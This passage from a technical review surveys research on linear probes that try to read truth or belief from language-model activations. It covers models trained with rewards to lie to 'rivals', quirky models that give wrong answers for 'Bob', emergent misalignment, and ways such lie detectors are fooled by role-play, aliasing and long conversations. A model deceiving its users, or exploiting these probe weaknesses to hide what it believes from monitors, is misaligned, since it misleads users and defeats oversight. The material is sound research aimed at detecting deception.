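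Cluster normalisation does this without anyone needing to know about the words. It first averages the activations of the two texts in each pair. Truth should cancel out in this average because one text is true and the other false, but the last word should remain because both texts contain it. A clustering algorithm then groups pairs with similar averages, and the method subtracts means and rescales the activations within each group. Researchers can then run CCS or any other label-free search.

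Laurito and colleagues tested the method with 50 probe fits per experiment. The table shows average accuracies on Mistral-7B. The last two rows use true and false claims, including many common misconceptions, with either a plain prompt or the Professor Smith prompt.

| Experiment | Method | Usual subtraction | Cluster normalisation | Labelled probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 53% | 77% | 94% |
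| Random words | Top principal component | 51% | 81% | 94% |
| Alice's stated opinion | CCS | 56% | 77% | 85% |
| Alice's stated opinion | Top principal component | 68% | 69% | 85% |
| Misconceptions, plain prompt | CCS | 66% | 65% | 81% |
| Misconceptions, professor prompt | CCS | 76% | 76% | 81% |

The method works well against random words, and it usually helped on the five other models too. But on Phi-2, it made probes worse when the prompt included Alice's opinion. Canavan and colleagues found that it did not noticeably improve accuracy when a professor endorsed one of two solutions.

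Cluster normalisation also cannot remove a rival feature that, like truth, takes opposite values within each pair. If "Yes" is the more likely answer to a question, "No" is the less likely one, so likelihood cancels out in the average and remains after the average is subtracted. The same is true of common acceptance. Alice's bias against companies would also be a problem. The algorithm might put all the company texts in one group, but within that group her answer is always the opposite of the correct one, so subtracting the group's average would remove neither. Laurito and colleagues say the method can't distinguish a model's knowledge from that of a character it simulates, so the choice of prompt matters as much with the method as without it.

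### Perfect aliasing

Sometimes the data used to fit a probe can't distinguish truth from a rival feature, even in principle. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrates this with labelled probes and a game. A system prompt tells the model that a flag is set to 0 or 1. A user who claims to be an ally or a rival then asks for the value. The model is supposed to tell allies the truth and give rivals the wrong value. It answers with a letter whose meaning changes every time, so no letter always stands for 1.

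Suppose researchers fit a truth probe only on conversations with allies, where the true value and the answer the game calls for are always the same. A probe trained to predict one receives the same labels as a probe trained to predict the other, so the two are the same probe. Jayabahu calls this complete overlap "perfect aliasing". Neither more conversations with allies nor high accuracy on new ones would show whether the probe tracks the true value or the answer the game calls for.

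With rivals, the two readings make opposite predictions. Take one conversation in which the flag is 1 and another in which it is 0. The game calls for the answers 0 and 1. If the probe scores the first conversation higher, it has ranked the pair correctly as a truth probe and incorrectly as a probe for the required answer. The same holds for every such pair, so the two AUROCs must sum to one:

AUROC for the required answer = 1 − AUROC for truth

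Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B to play the game, and the model gave a false answer to every rival in the test. At the last layer, the probe fitted on conversations with allies had an average AUROC for truth of 0.006 with rivals, over three training runs. The same probe had an AUROC of 0.994 for the answer the game called for. A new truth probe, fitted on conversations with both allies and rivals, had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same activations, so the first probe's low score does not show that the model had learned to hide the truth.

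The low score therefore did not show that information about the truth had disappeared. Aliasing also doesn't always make a probe follow the required answer. In two models that gave every rival the same answer regardless of the flag, probes fitted on allies still had AUROCs for truth of 0.815 and 0.969. Among the models where the probe's ranking reversed at the last layer, all those examined layer by layer had a correct ranking at some earlier layer. Whether a probe fitted on conversations with allies follows the truth or the required answer therefore depends on something other than the labels.

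The comparison between the two probes has several weaknesses. The second probe learned from about 700 conversations and the first from about 350, and Jayabahu did not repeat the experiment with equal numbers. Fitting the second probe also required labelled examples of the model lying, which researchers may not have for a model they have not yet caught lying. The most serious problem is that the prompt states the flag's value, so a probe could succeed by reading a copy of that value, regardless of how the model interpreted it.

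To address this last problem, Jayabahu tried prompts that required a small inference, such as whether one queue was longer than another. On a version of Gemma-2-9B that had only been told to deceive rivals, a probe did no better than guessing up to layer 16 but reached an AUROC of 1.000 in later layers. When the prompt stated the value, a probe could read it by layer 4. The delay suggests that the probe in later layers was reading the result of a comparison rather than a copied word. Three attempts to train models with rewards to lie to rivals about an inferred value failed, so the main result remains untested for inferred values. The same study found that fitting a new probe for each prompt can give different results from keeping one frozen.

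Aliasing can be hard to notice in ordinary data. Jayabahu compares the game to work by Bürger and colleagues, who found that a truth direction fitted only on affirmative sentences mixes truth with a feature that reverses under negation. The two features agreed on all the affirmative sentences, so they could not be separated until negated sentences were added.

### Likelihood, common acceptance and preferred answers

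Language models tend to assign high probability to true sentences, especially when trained to be honest. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) warns that truth in natural text also correlates with style, topic and how often a claim appears. To avoid these confounds, the study trains models in a toy world where each subject has one correct attribute and a small share of the training examples contain a random wrong one. This removes style and topic, but it does not fully separate truth from frequency, since the correct attribute still appears most often with its subject.

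Common acceptance is harder to separate from truth, because most people are right about most things they are sure of. The two differ, for example, in errors that people used to believe. Sturgeon and colleagues trained a probe on labelled examples to distinguish false claims that people of a given era accepted from false claims that they did not. Its direction was almost orthogonal to their truth probe's, which suggests that the model represents the two distinctions separately. But orthogonal directions can still give correlated scores, so the truth probe may respond partly to acceptance. That would fit the fairly high scores it gave to old errors.

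A subtler rival is the answer the model is most likely to give. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, distinguish this from the likelihood of a particular text. A model might answer a question with "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital is Paris", with probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. They call the set of texts that give the same answer an answer basin, and the total probability of those texts, here 0.6, its mass. They propose that probes for correctness mostly track this mass.

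To test the idea, they trained probes on pairs of one correct and one wrong answer, always labelling the correct answer as positive. One kind of probe was trained on questions for which the model gave more probability mass to the correct answer, and the other on questions for which it gave more to the wrong one. They then used both kinds to pick answers to the same new questions. As a baseline, they picked the answer whose words had the highest average log-probability. Across four models and three sets of questions, about science, social bias and safety, the first kind of probe beat the baseline in all 12 combinations, while the second did worse than the baseline in all 12, even though its training labels were also accurate.

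Yu and colleagues also trained probes only on pairs of wrong answers, to predict which one the model gave more probability mass. On science questions, such a probe on Qwen2.5-7B then chose the correct answer 78% of the time, compared with 50% for the baseline and 79% for a probe trained on pairs with large differences in mass. This worked because the model usually gives the correct answer the most mass.

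These results weaken the claim that such probes detect truth more than the claim that they detect belief. When a model answers a quiz and has no reason to deceive, its preferred answer is a reasonable guide to what it believes, so a belief probe should follow that answer. The experiment can't separate belief from answer mass because it includes no cases in which the model would knowingly give an answer it doesn't believe. Researchers need role-play, rewards for lying or something similar to create such cases.

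### Lie detectors under role-play

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, created such cases with 15 characters who reject established facts, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a loyal Party member from *1984*. They asked Llama 3.3 70B and two Gemma models about 1,500 questions, once as a helpful assistant and once in character. They kept only questions that the assistant answered correctly and the character answered wrongly. They then tested eight linear probes from earlier work, none of which used CCS. Most had learned from labelled statements or from examples of honest and dishonest behaviour.

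In the basic test, every true answer follows the assistant's prompt and every false answer follows a character's prompt. A probe could therefore succeed by recognising the prompt, which is another case of aliasing. In a second test, von Klinski and colleagues placed both answers after the character's prompt, so that only the answers differed. They also built three data sets in which truth and a rival always point in opposite directions:

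- Likelihood: the model plays a quiz in which false answers earn points. After 16 rounds, most of them with false answers, the next false answer is much more likely than the true one.
- Persona belief: the prompt says, for example, that Nora privately believes 7 × 6 is 13, but that the reply may agree or disagree with her.
- Compliance: the prompt demands an answer in square brackets. The correct answer to 7 + 6 appears in round brackets, as (13), and the wrong one appears as [11].

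The table gives AUROCs on Llama for some of the earlier probes and for a new one:

| What the probe learned from | Separate prompts | Shared character prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain true and false statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
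| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The "Did you lie?" probe does well when the prompts differ, but ranks the answers largely in reverse when the prompts are the same. All the probes in the table except the new one score a wrong answer in the correct brackets higher than a correct answer in the wrong brackets. Only one of the eight earlier probes scored above 0.5 on this test, and its direction was reversed on some of the other tests.

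The new probe was trained on simple facts about cities, Spanish words and chemical elements. Some training examples instruct the model to answer wrongly, for instance by saying "No" when asked whether oxygen has the symbol O. The examples include both answers, and "Yes" is still labeled true. In these examples, the false answer is therefore the one that follows the instruction and is more likely as text. Von Klinski and colleagues say the perfect scores on the last three tests are not very surprising, because they designed the training data to remove those rivals. The result with a shared character prompt is more impressive, because the training data included no such characters.

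A probe can pass all three of these tests and still follow something other than belief. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe had a nearly perfect AUROC on each test, but only 0.171 with a shared character prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that there are probably other rivals they have not identified.

None of these data can distinguish a probe for belief from one for truth or accepted fact. The researchers define a model's default belief as what it consistently says as an assistant with no incentive to lie, and they discarded questions on which that answer was wrong, so belief, truth and accepted fact agree on every remaining question. The new probe can distinguish the assistant's belief from a flat-earther's, but the results can't show whether it would report the assistant's belief when the assistant is mistaken.

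### Making belief and its rivals disagree

All of these studies can tell whether a probe measures belief or a rival feature only if the two differ somewhere in the data. If they match on 95% of 400 questions, a probe that tracks only the rival will still match belief on 380 of them. Only the other 20 questions can reveal the problem, and a researcher who reports average accuracy may never examine them separately. A better data set would have the two differ on about half of the questions. This has to be done for each rival, because a data set that separates belief from likelihood may not separate it from compliance.

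Researchers can apply part of this rule without truth labels, since they often know the value of the rival feature. Suppose they add "Banana" to a random 200 of 400 film reviews and "Shed" to the other 200. The added word is unrelated to what the reviews say, so a belief probe should classify about the same share of each group as positive. A gap of more than ten percentage points would occur by chance only about one time in 20. If the probe classifies 95% of the "Banana" reviews as positive but only 5% of the "Shed" reviews, it is tracking the word. Farquhar and colleagues recommend checks of this kind for any new method.

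A similar check works for likelihood and compliance. Researchers can score the same claim in two contexts, one that makes it a likely answer and one that makes it unlikely, and see how much the score changes. The contexts must not give the model evidence about the claim, as an expert's endorsement would. Offering the model points for false answers meets this condition, because the points have no bearing on whether 11 is prime.

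Such checks can rule out a probe but can't fix it. When a probe is trained with labels on cases where truth and a rival feature disagree, the labels determine which one it tracks. A search without labels has no such guidance. In the experiment with random words, truth and the last word disagreed on about half of the reviews, but the searches still found the word because it was more prominent. Cluster normalisation can remove some prominent rivals, but only if they are the same in both texts of a pair.

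One compromise is to label only undisputed facts and present them in contexts that reverse the rival features, as von Klinski and colleagues did with chemical symbols. Researchers then need no labels for the difficult questions they want to use the probe on. This method can separate truth from likelihood, compliance and the opinions of characters, because researchers control all three through the prompt.

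Researchers can't control common acceptance through prompts, because prompts don't change what people in general accept. To separate belief from common acceptance, they still need claims on which the model disagrees with most people, and they have to learn of the disagreement from a source other than the probe.

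## Whether a probe means the same thing in every context

A probe may track belief in short factual questions, where researchers can check it, but track something else in a role-play or a long conversation, where they most want to use it. Psychologists face a similar problem when they compare groups. If students in Japan outscore students in the United States on a mathematics test, the Japanese students may know more mathematics, or the translators may have made some questions easier. A test has measurement invariance if people with the same ability have the same chance of getting each score, whichever group they belong to. For a belief probe, the score must depend on how strongly the model believes a statement, not on the context in which the statement appears. Herrmann and Levinstein's uniformity criterion requires something similar across topics.

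### Levels of invariance

Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, defines the property with an equation:

F(x | w, v) = F(x | w)

Here x is a score, w is the attribute the score is meant to measure, v is the group, and F is the distribution of scores. People with the same level of the attribute should have the same distribution of scores, whatever their group. For a probe, w is the strength of the model's belief in a statement and v is the context. The equation allows a model to believe different things in different contexts, just as it allows one country's students to know more mathematics than another's.

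A test that is invariant across one set of groups may not be invariant across a finer set. Meredith notes that a test can be invariant between men and women but not when researchers also divide them by age. Likewise, a probe that works in short role-plays may fail in long ones.

Wu, Li and Zumbo (2007), in *Decoding the Meaning of Factorial Invariance*, explain the idea with the equation of a straight line. A version for probes is

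score = a + b × belief + error

where belief runs from 0 (complete disbelief) to 1 (complete belief). The intercept, a, is the average score of a statement that the model completely disbelieves. The slope, b, is the difference in average score between complete belief and complete disbelief. Each context may have its own intercept, slope and spread of errors. Psychologists distinguish four levels of invariance, each of which adds a requirement to the one before:

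| Level | What must be the same in every context | What this allows |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | The direction that reflects belief | Researchers can use one direction everywhere, though its scale may vary. |
| Metric, or weak | The slope | A gap of 2 points between two statements means the same difference in belief everywhere. |
| Scalar, or strong | The intercept | A score of 2 means the same belief everywhere, so one threshold works. |
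| Strict | The spread of errors | The probe is equally precise everywhere. |

If even the first level fails, the scores may reflect different constructs in different groups, and *Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method* concludes that researchers then can't compare the groups' scores. The last level matters for fairness. Meredith argues that if a test is less precise for one group of job applicants, equally qualified people will have different chances of being hired. Similarly, a monitor that flags statements a model disbelieves could flag equally disbelieved statements at different rates in short and long conversations.

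Wu and colleagues cite a review of applied psychology in which 99% of the studies compared slopes between groups but only 12% compared intercepts. Researchers who use probes also tend to neglect intercepts, because their usual measure, the AUROC, doesn't change when every score in a context rises by the same amount.

### Anchor items

Here are invented scores for six statements. For plain questions, the intercept is −2 and the slope is 4. When the model plays a character, the intercept rises to 2 and nothing else changes:

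| Statement | Belief | Score, plain question | Score, role-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats are mammals. | 1 | 2.5 | 6.5 |
| Paris is in France. | 1 | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| 22 + 59 = 81. | 1 | 1.5 | 5.5 |
| Cats are reptiles. | 0 | −1.5 | 2.5 |
| Paris is in Spain. | 0 | −2.0 | 2.0 |
| 22 + 59 = 237. | 0 | −2.5 | 1.5 |

In each context, every true statement scores above every false one, so the AUROC is 1 in both. But a threshold of 0, which classifies the plain questions perfectly, labels all six statements "true" in the role-play. Someone who looked only at these labels might conclude that the role-play had made the model believe that cats are reptiles.

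When a probe's scores change between contexts, the scores alone can't show whether the model's beliefs changed or the relation between belief and score did. For example, the score for "Paris is in Spain" might rise from −2 in one context to 2 in another. The model may have come to believe the statement while the intercept (the score of a rejected statement) stayed at −2, or it may still reject the statement while the intercept rose to 2. Both explanations fit the scores exactly. Scoring more statements does not help if the model's beliefs about all of them may have changed.

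Psychologists handle this with anchor items, questions they have independent reasons to think work the same way in both groups. For a probe, anchors are statements in which we expect the model's belief to stay the same. Suppose we are confident that the model still accepts "Paris is in France" and rejects "Paris is in Spain" during the role-play. Their scores of 6 and 2 give an intercept of 2 and a slope of 4. If the score for the claim that an aether carries light rises from −2 to 4, the model's belief in it has gone from 0 to (4 − 2)/4 = 0.5. Using the old intercept would have given (4 + 2)/4 = 1.5, which is more than complete belief.

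Using anchors requires assuming that the model's beliefs about them stay the same across contexts, and that the context affects the scores of the anchors and of the claim under study in the same way. Researchers can't verify either assumption with the probe itself, so they need other evidence, such as how the model answers and acts.

### Negation

Early probes trained on labelled statements did not generalize to negated ones. Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes on LLaMA 30b with labelled statements about animals, cities, companies and other subjects, then tested them on negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Five of the six probes did worse than chance. Accuracy was still poor after they added 550 labelled negations, along with the un-negated versions of the test statements, to the training data.

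A probe that ignored "doesn't" would give "The earth doesn't orbit the sun" the same high score as "The earth orbits the sun", although the negated sentence is false. The slope of its score against truth would be positive for affirmative sentences and negative for negated ones.

The mixture that Bürger and colleagues found in truth directions fitted only on affirmative sentences can also reverse the ranking. Suppose the first of two activations depends only on truth, and the second matches it in affirmative sentences but has the opposite sign in negated ones. A probe with weights of 1 and 2 then gives these scores:

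| Sentence | Activations | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative, true | (1, 1) | 3 |
| Affirmative, false | (−1, −1) | −3 |
| Negated, true | (1, −1) | −1 |
| Negated, false | (−1, 1) | 1 |

This probe and one that uses only the first activation are both perfect on affirmative sentences alone. Adding negated sentences to the training data favours the second probe, which has the same slope for both kinds of sentence.

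More recent models seem to have less of this problem. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained four kinds of labelled probe on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on negations of the same statements. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B. They succeeded on four in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, on five in Llama-3.1-70B, and on all six in its instruction-tuned version. In the more capable models, the kind of probe made little difference. Bao and colleagues conclude that the earlier failures occurred because the models did not represent truth consistently, not because of the probes.

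However, they count any AUROC above 0.5 as success, which is a low standard. It shows that higher scores tend to go with truth in both kinds of sentence, but the slopes could still be very different, and a threshold set on affirmative sentences could misclassify most negated ones. A weak model might also misunderstand negated sentences and hold false beliefs about them, in which case a good belief probe should score them wrongly. Asking the model whether the same negated sentences are true would help distinguish errors in the probe from false beliefs in the model.

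Bao and colleagues tested whether their probes would seem to find a truth direction where none existed. They replaced Llama-3.1-8B's weights with random numbers and trained the probes on statements about animals. The AUROC on new statements was between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the real model. The real model's probes, when trained on simple statements, also transferred to pairs of statements joined by "and" or "or", though for three topics they did noticeably worse with "or".

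### When scores depend on the other questions

In label-free probes, mean subtraction makes a question's score depend on which other questions are in the sample. Suppose that, along some direction, every true text has an activation of 1 and every false text −1. For "Are cats mammals?", the "Yes" text is then 2 higher than the "No" text. If "Yes" is the right answer to half the questions, the "Yes" texts and the "No" texts each average 0, so subtracting the averages changes nothing. If "Yes" is right for 90% of them, the averages are 0.8 and −0.8, and subtracting them reduces the difference from 2 to 0.4. For a question whose right answer is "No", the difference goes from −2 to −3.6.

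If p is the share of questions whose right answer is "Yes", the difference after subtraction is

±2 − 2(2p − 1)

with a plus sign if the answer is "Yes" and a minus sign if it is "No". The slope stays the same, but the intercept depends on p. The model's activations for the question about cats are identical in both samples, so its belief can't have changed.

The probe still outputs "Yes" for the question about cats, but by a much smaller margin. On a harder question, the true and false texts might be at 0.5 and −0.5. The difference would then fall from 1 to −0.6, and the probe would wrongly output "No".

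This matters most for rare events. Suppose a monitor checks every plan a model proposes with the question "Is this plan dangerous?", and the right answer is "No" 99% of the time. Harmless plans would score −0.04 and dangerous ones 3.96. Small random errors would push almost half of the harmless plans above 0, so the monitor would be useless unless someone moved the threshold.

Burns and colleagues balanced the answers in their data sets, so they would not have seen this effect. In later experiments with unbalanced answers, CCS became less accurate on film reviews as the imbalance grew, and its AUROC fell too. A change in the intercept alone would not change the AUROC, so the imbalance probably also makes it harder to find the right direction. The decline was smaller on a data set about whether one sentence implies another.

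Researchers could avoid the problem by computing the averages once, on a balanced set of easy questions, and using them everywhere. But they would need to know the answers to those questions, and fixed averages, unlike recomputed ones, would not remove a shift that a new context causes in all the "Yes" texts or all the "No" texts. The transfer of CCS from product reviews to other tasks relied on recomputed averages, so it does not show that a fixed threshold would carry over.

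### Frozen and refitted probes

Researchers who compare contexts must also choose whether to fit a new probe in each one or reuse a single frozen probe. Jayabahu shows how much this choice can matter, using labelled probes and the game in which a model should tell allies a flag's value and lie about it to rivals. The experiment used 15 versions of a system prompt that instructed Llama-3.1-8B to deceive rivals. In one comparison, Jayabahu fitted a new probe to conversations with allies under each prompt and tested it on conversations with rivals. In the other, Jayabahu took a probe fitted under one reference prompt and applied it unchanged to the remaining 14.

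The refitted probes had AUROCs for truth ranging from 0.080 to 1.000, while the frozen probe's ranged from 0.875 to 1.000. The gap was widest for one prompt. Under that prompt, both probes classified every held-out conversation with an ally correctly, but when the same conversations were with rivals, the refitted probe's AUROC was 0.080 and the frozen probe's was 0.986.

The activations are the same for both numbers, so the difference must come from the probes. The likely cause is that truth and the required answer are perfectly aliased in conversations with allies. The model's behaviour does not explain the pattern, because two prompts that led it to lie to rivals about 80% of the time gave refitted AUROCs of 0.998 and 0.080. Someone who saw only the refitted probes might wrongly think that certain wordings made the model reverse its representation of the truth.

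A frozen probe's meaning can change between contexts even though its formula stays the same. Jayabahu fitted probes on prompts that stated the flag's value, then applied them unchanged to prompts from which the model had to infer it. On a version of Gemma-2-9B, the frozen probes' AUROC fell as low as 0.282, whereas probes refitted to the new prompts reached 1.000. A researcher who trusted the frozen probe would have wrongly concluded that the activations no longer ranked the flag's values correctly. Jayabahu recommends reporting both frozen and refitted probes before interpreting a difference between contexts as a change in the model.

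### Personas and fine-tuned copies

In their role-play study, Sturgeon and colleagues trained labelled probes on bare statements but applied them to statements inside a chat. The chat format shifted the scores as a whole but largely preserved their order, so the intercept changed while the direction stayed useful. On ordinary statements, the AUROC was 0.92 in Llama 3.3 70B and 0.99 in Qwen 3 8B, although it was no better than chance in some of Llama's earlier layers.

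Their 0-to-1 scale corrects for such shifts because it uses ordinary false and true statements as anchors. For every error that a historical character would have accepted, such as the aether, they also included anchors on the same topic that were false and that the character would have rejected. If training a model to play a Victorian physicist raised the scores of all claims about light, the scores of both kinds of claim would rise equally.

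Training also changes a model's weights, which can rotate the truth direction, so Sturgeon and colleagues compared frozen probes with retrained ones. Training on 300 question-and-answer examples per character rotated the direction only a little: the cosine between the old and new directions was 0.97 in one comparison and 0.82 in another. Open Character Training, a more intensive method, lowered the cosine to 0.40. It teaches a model a written account of the character's outlook, then trains it on reflections in the character's voice.

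Retrained probes showed two effects of Open Character Training on Llama. Errors that the character would have accepted rose by 0.20 relative to other false claims on the same topics, and modern truths that the character would have rejected fell by 0.15 relative to truths it would have accepted. Only the first effect appeared with the frozen probe. Sturgeon and colleagues found some behavioural support for the second, since the trained models denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model. But a model can deny a truth because its character would, so this does not establish that the retrained probe measured belief correctly.

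The evidence is stronger for emergent misalignment, in which training on something narrow, such as bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly in general. The truth direction rotated here too, with a cosine of about 0.58. On Llama, retrained probes scored false claims that denied historical atrocities or endorsed the people responsible 0.28 higher than before, and the frozen probe showed at least as large a rise. When challenged, the model also defended 56% of a wider set of false claims, while the original model defended almost none. Refitting the probes could not explain all of this, though both kinds of probe might still be measuring something other than belief.

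*Social Priors* (Kumar, Eilender and Anderson, 2026) tested whether training had changed what models take to be true about people. They trained copies of Qwen3-32B on invented reports about the users of AI chatbots. Depending on the copy, the reports described most users as helping others, exploiting others, pursuing legitimate goals of their own or simply getting a task done. They then fitted a truth direction to the original model, using labelled statements about cities and Spanish translations together with their negations, and applied it unchanged to the copies. In each copy, the direction scored claims from that copy's own reports as truer than claims from the other three sets.

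This comparison doesn't depend on the intercept because it is between claims within a single copy. A copy's own claims might still score higher if the direction responds to familiar text, since the copy had read thousands of documents repeating them. Kumar and colleagues therefore also tested negated claims and found the effect robust. This test helps because familiar wording alone should raise the scores of both a claim and its negation.

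The copies' behaviour also fits a change in belief. In a game where a player can send up to $10 to a partner who may return some of the proceeds, the copies trained on reports of exploitation sent an average of $0.08 to a person with a record of keeping almost everything, but $7.19 to a random device with the same record. They therefore distrusted people specifically, as one would expect if they had accepted the reports.

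### Evidence and irrelevant text

A belief probe's score should change when the context contains good evidence, because that evidence should change what the model believes. Schouten and colleagues tested whether probe scores change with evidence but not with other text. One question is whether New York has its shortest period of daylight in December or June. Before the answer, the prompt may state that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December falls in winter there. In other versions, random characters or unrelated facts replace these premises.

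The table shows results for Llama-2-7B on science questions of this kind. The label-free probe looks for mirror images, and the labelled probe uses logistic regression. The last two columns give the ratio of the change caused by irrelevant text to the change caused by real premises, so a value of 1 means the two changes were equally large.

| Probe | Texts used for training | Score with no premise | Supporting premises | Contradicting premises | Random characters | Unrelated facts |
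|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-free | without premises | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 1.04 | 1.22 |
| Label-free | with premises | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Labelled | without premises | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.24 | 1.04 | 0.90 |
| Labelled | with premises | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.58 |

When the premises were relevant, the outputs of all four probes moved in the right direction on average. But the outputs of the probes trained without premises changed about as much after a string of random characters as after real evidence. Training with premises roughly halved this problem.

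The irrelevant text works here like an anchor item, because random characters give the model no reason to change its belief about New York. Much of the movement in the scores therefore probably comes from a change in how the scores relate to the model's beliefs, not from a change in the beliefs themselves. But the text may really have swayed these models, which have 7 to 13 billion parameters and date from 2023 and 2024. In either case, a single score taken after a long prompt may depend as much on the presence of other text as on what that text says.

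Schouten and colleagues also compared the same premises when the prompt called them correct and when it called them incorrect. Instruction tuning made one model, OLMo-7B, more sensitive to this difference in its later layers. The tuned model seemed more inclined to accept what the prompt asserted, even against its own assessment. A probe's score could therefore rise because the model is assuming a claim for the sake of the conversation rather than believing it.

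### Long conversations

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, began by fitting a labelled direction to Gemma 3 27B's activations on basic yes-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. They then told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it two examples of false answers. The model's accuracy on general questions dropped from 99% to 12%, as the game required, and the probe's ranking also reversed. The two examples almost certainly didn't change the model's beliefs about physics, so the direction must have followed something closer to the answer that the situation called for.

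Lampinen and colleagues therefore added opposite-day questions, still labelled by their true answers, to the training data. The new direction ranked right answers above wrong ones whether or not the model was playing opposite day. They then replayed two long conversations to the model as though it had taken part in them. In one, a chatbot discusses its own consciousness, and in the other, a chatbot teaches the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god.

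The measure was the probe's score for the factual answer to each question minus its score for the false one. On general science questions, which served as anchors, this gap stayed roughly the same throughout both conversations. It became negative on questions about the topic of the conversation, meaning that the probe scored false answers higher. The model's own answers changed in a similar way. After the chakra conversation, it still answered 95% of general questions correctly, but its accuracy on questions about chakras fell from 78% to zero. The consciousness questions are harder to interpret because people disagree about the right answers.

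The stable anchors rule out a reversal of the probe across the whole context, but not one that affects only the topic. Psychologists call this differential item functioning, which *Measurement invariance of the kidney disease and quality of life instrument (KDQOL-SF)* describes as individual items getting different average responses from groups with the same level of the attribute. A direction that tracked the opinions of the character the model was playing would produce the observed pattern, since a spiritual teacher can agree with everyone else about sound in a vacuum. Anchors on the same topic would be more informative, such as false claims about chakras that even the teacher would reject.

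Two further experiments support the explanation that the scores follow a role. In one, the replayed text was an argument between two copies of a language model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it. The scores swung back and forth as the model took each side, faster than a settled belief would be expected to change. The scores changed much less in the other experiment, where the model appeared to have written a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun or a language model that becomes conscious. Lampinen and colleagues interpret the changes as role-play rather than a deeper change in what the model knows. Smaller versions of Gemma showed weaker effects, with little change in the smallest, so the problem may grow with a model's ability to adapt to its context.

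Even the anchors were not completely reliable. When the researchers added a final exchange to the chakra conversation in which the model criticised its earlier answers, the probe's scores on that topic moved partly back towards the truth. But the gap in scores between right and wrong answers to the general science questions shrank, even though the model still got about 95% of them right. If the model's beliefs about science were as stable as its answers, the probe was no longer measuring belief in the same way.

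CCS did worse than the probes trained on labels. Lampinen and colleagues ran it 100 times and kept the 70 runs that classified at least 90% of held-out general questions correctly outside any conversation. These probes usually did better than chance on the questions about consciousness and chakras too when no conversation came first. After a conversation, they often did worse than chance on those questions, and many did so on general science as well. A researcher could not use such a probe to tell whether the model had changed its mind about chakras, because the probe's classifications also flipped on facts that the model still answered correctly.

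## Models with known beliefs and tests of causal use

When a probe's classifications flip during a conversation, it would help to have independent evidence of what the model believes. A thermometer can be tested in melting ice, which is at 0°C whatever the thermometer shows. Tests on such known cases provide criterion evidence. For language models, researchers have to create the known cases. Some train a model to say something other than what it knows, and others train it to believe something false.

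### Quirky models

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) is an early attempt. Mallen and colleagues trained eight models separately on each of 12 data sets, producing 96 "quirky" models. Five of the data sets are arithmetic, and the others cover cities, authors, science, product reviews and whether one sentence implies another. The models answer correctly if the prompt contains the name "Alice" and make errors that follow simple rules if it contains "Bob". In addition problems with "Bob" in the prompt, for example, the models accept sums whose first digit is one too high, such as 22 + 59 = 91.

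The model's answers when the prompt names Alice show that it has the right information. Mallen and colleagues fitted probes on easy questions with Alice's name, where the model's output matches the right answer, and tested them on hard questions with Bob's name, where the two often differ.

The table shows how much of the gap between two reference probes each method closed. A probe trained to reproduce Bob's answers had an average AUROC of 0.53 for predicting the truth on his hard questions, which counts as 0%. A probe trained on correct answers reached 0.87 on Alice's hard questions, which counts as 100%.

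| Method | Labels | Fitted on Alice's easy questions | Fitted on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | yes | 75% | not tested |
| Difference between average true and false activations, contrast pairs | yes | 72% | not tested |
| Logistic regression on single texts | yes | 68% | not tested |
| CCS | only for the sign | 54% | 15% |
| Top principal component | only for the sign | 54% | 36% |

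The main reason to do without labels is to fit probes on questions nobody can answer. But the label-free probes got much worse when Mallen and colleagues fitted them on easy and hard questions from both characters. They were also sensitive to wording. On Mistral 7B, CCS closed 67% of the gap when all the prompts had the same form, but none of it when the prompts varied in style. Logistic regression on contrast pairs still closed 83% with varied prompts.

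The one advantage of the label-free probes was that if they worked on Alice's easy questions, they usually worked on Bob's hard ones too. Labelled probes in later layers sometimes tracked the model's output instead.

It is less clear that the models were hiding a belief. In four of the data sets, the question has the form "Does Bob think that this city is in the Northern hemisphere?", so a wrong answer about the city may correctly report what Bob thinks. The probes may also have followed Alice's opinion. Mallen and colleagues found that probes trained on Bob's answers did not simply follow the model's output when applied to prompts with Alice, so the models seem to represent both characters' answers, whichever one they give. The best reason to treat Alice's answers as the model's own is that the model had probably learned many of these facts before the training.

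### Knowledge a model does not reveal

Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, borrows the Concealed Information Test from forensic psychology. An examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible decoys and looks for a stronger reaction to the true one. Dingeto shows a model a multiple-choice question and compares its activations at the end of each option. The direction in activation space is the average difference between activations for right and wrong options, taken over questions that the model answers correctly when it has no reason to hide anything.

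This method is labelled because it uses correct answers. Dingeto also tried the top principal components of the options' activations, using labels only to choose among them. On general knowledge questions, this second method picked the right option 81.2% of the time, compared with 82.5% for the labelled direction.

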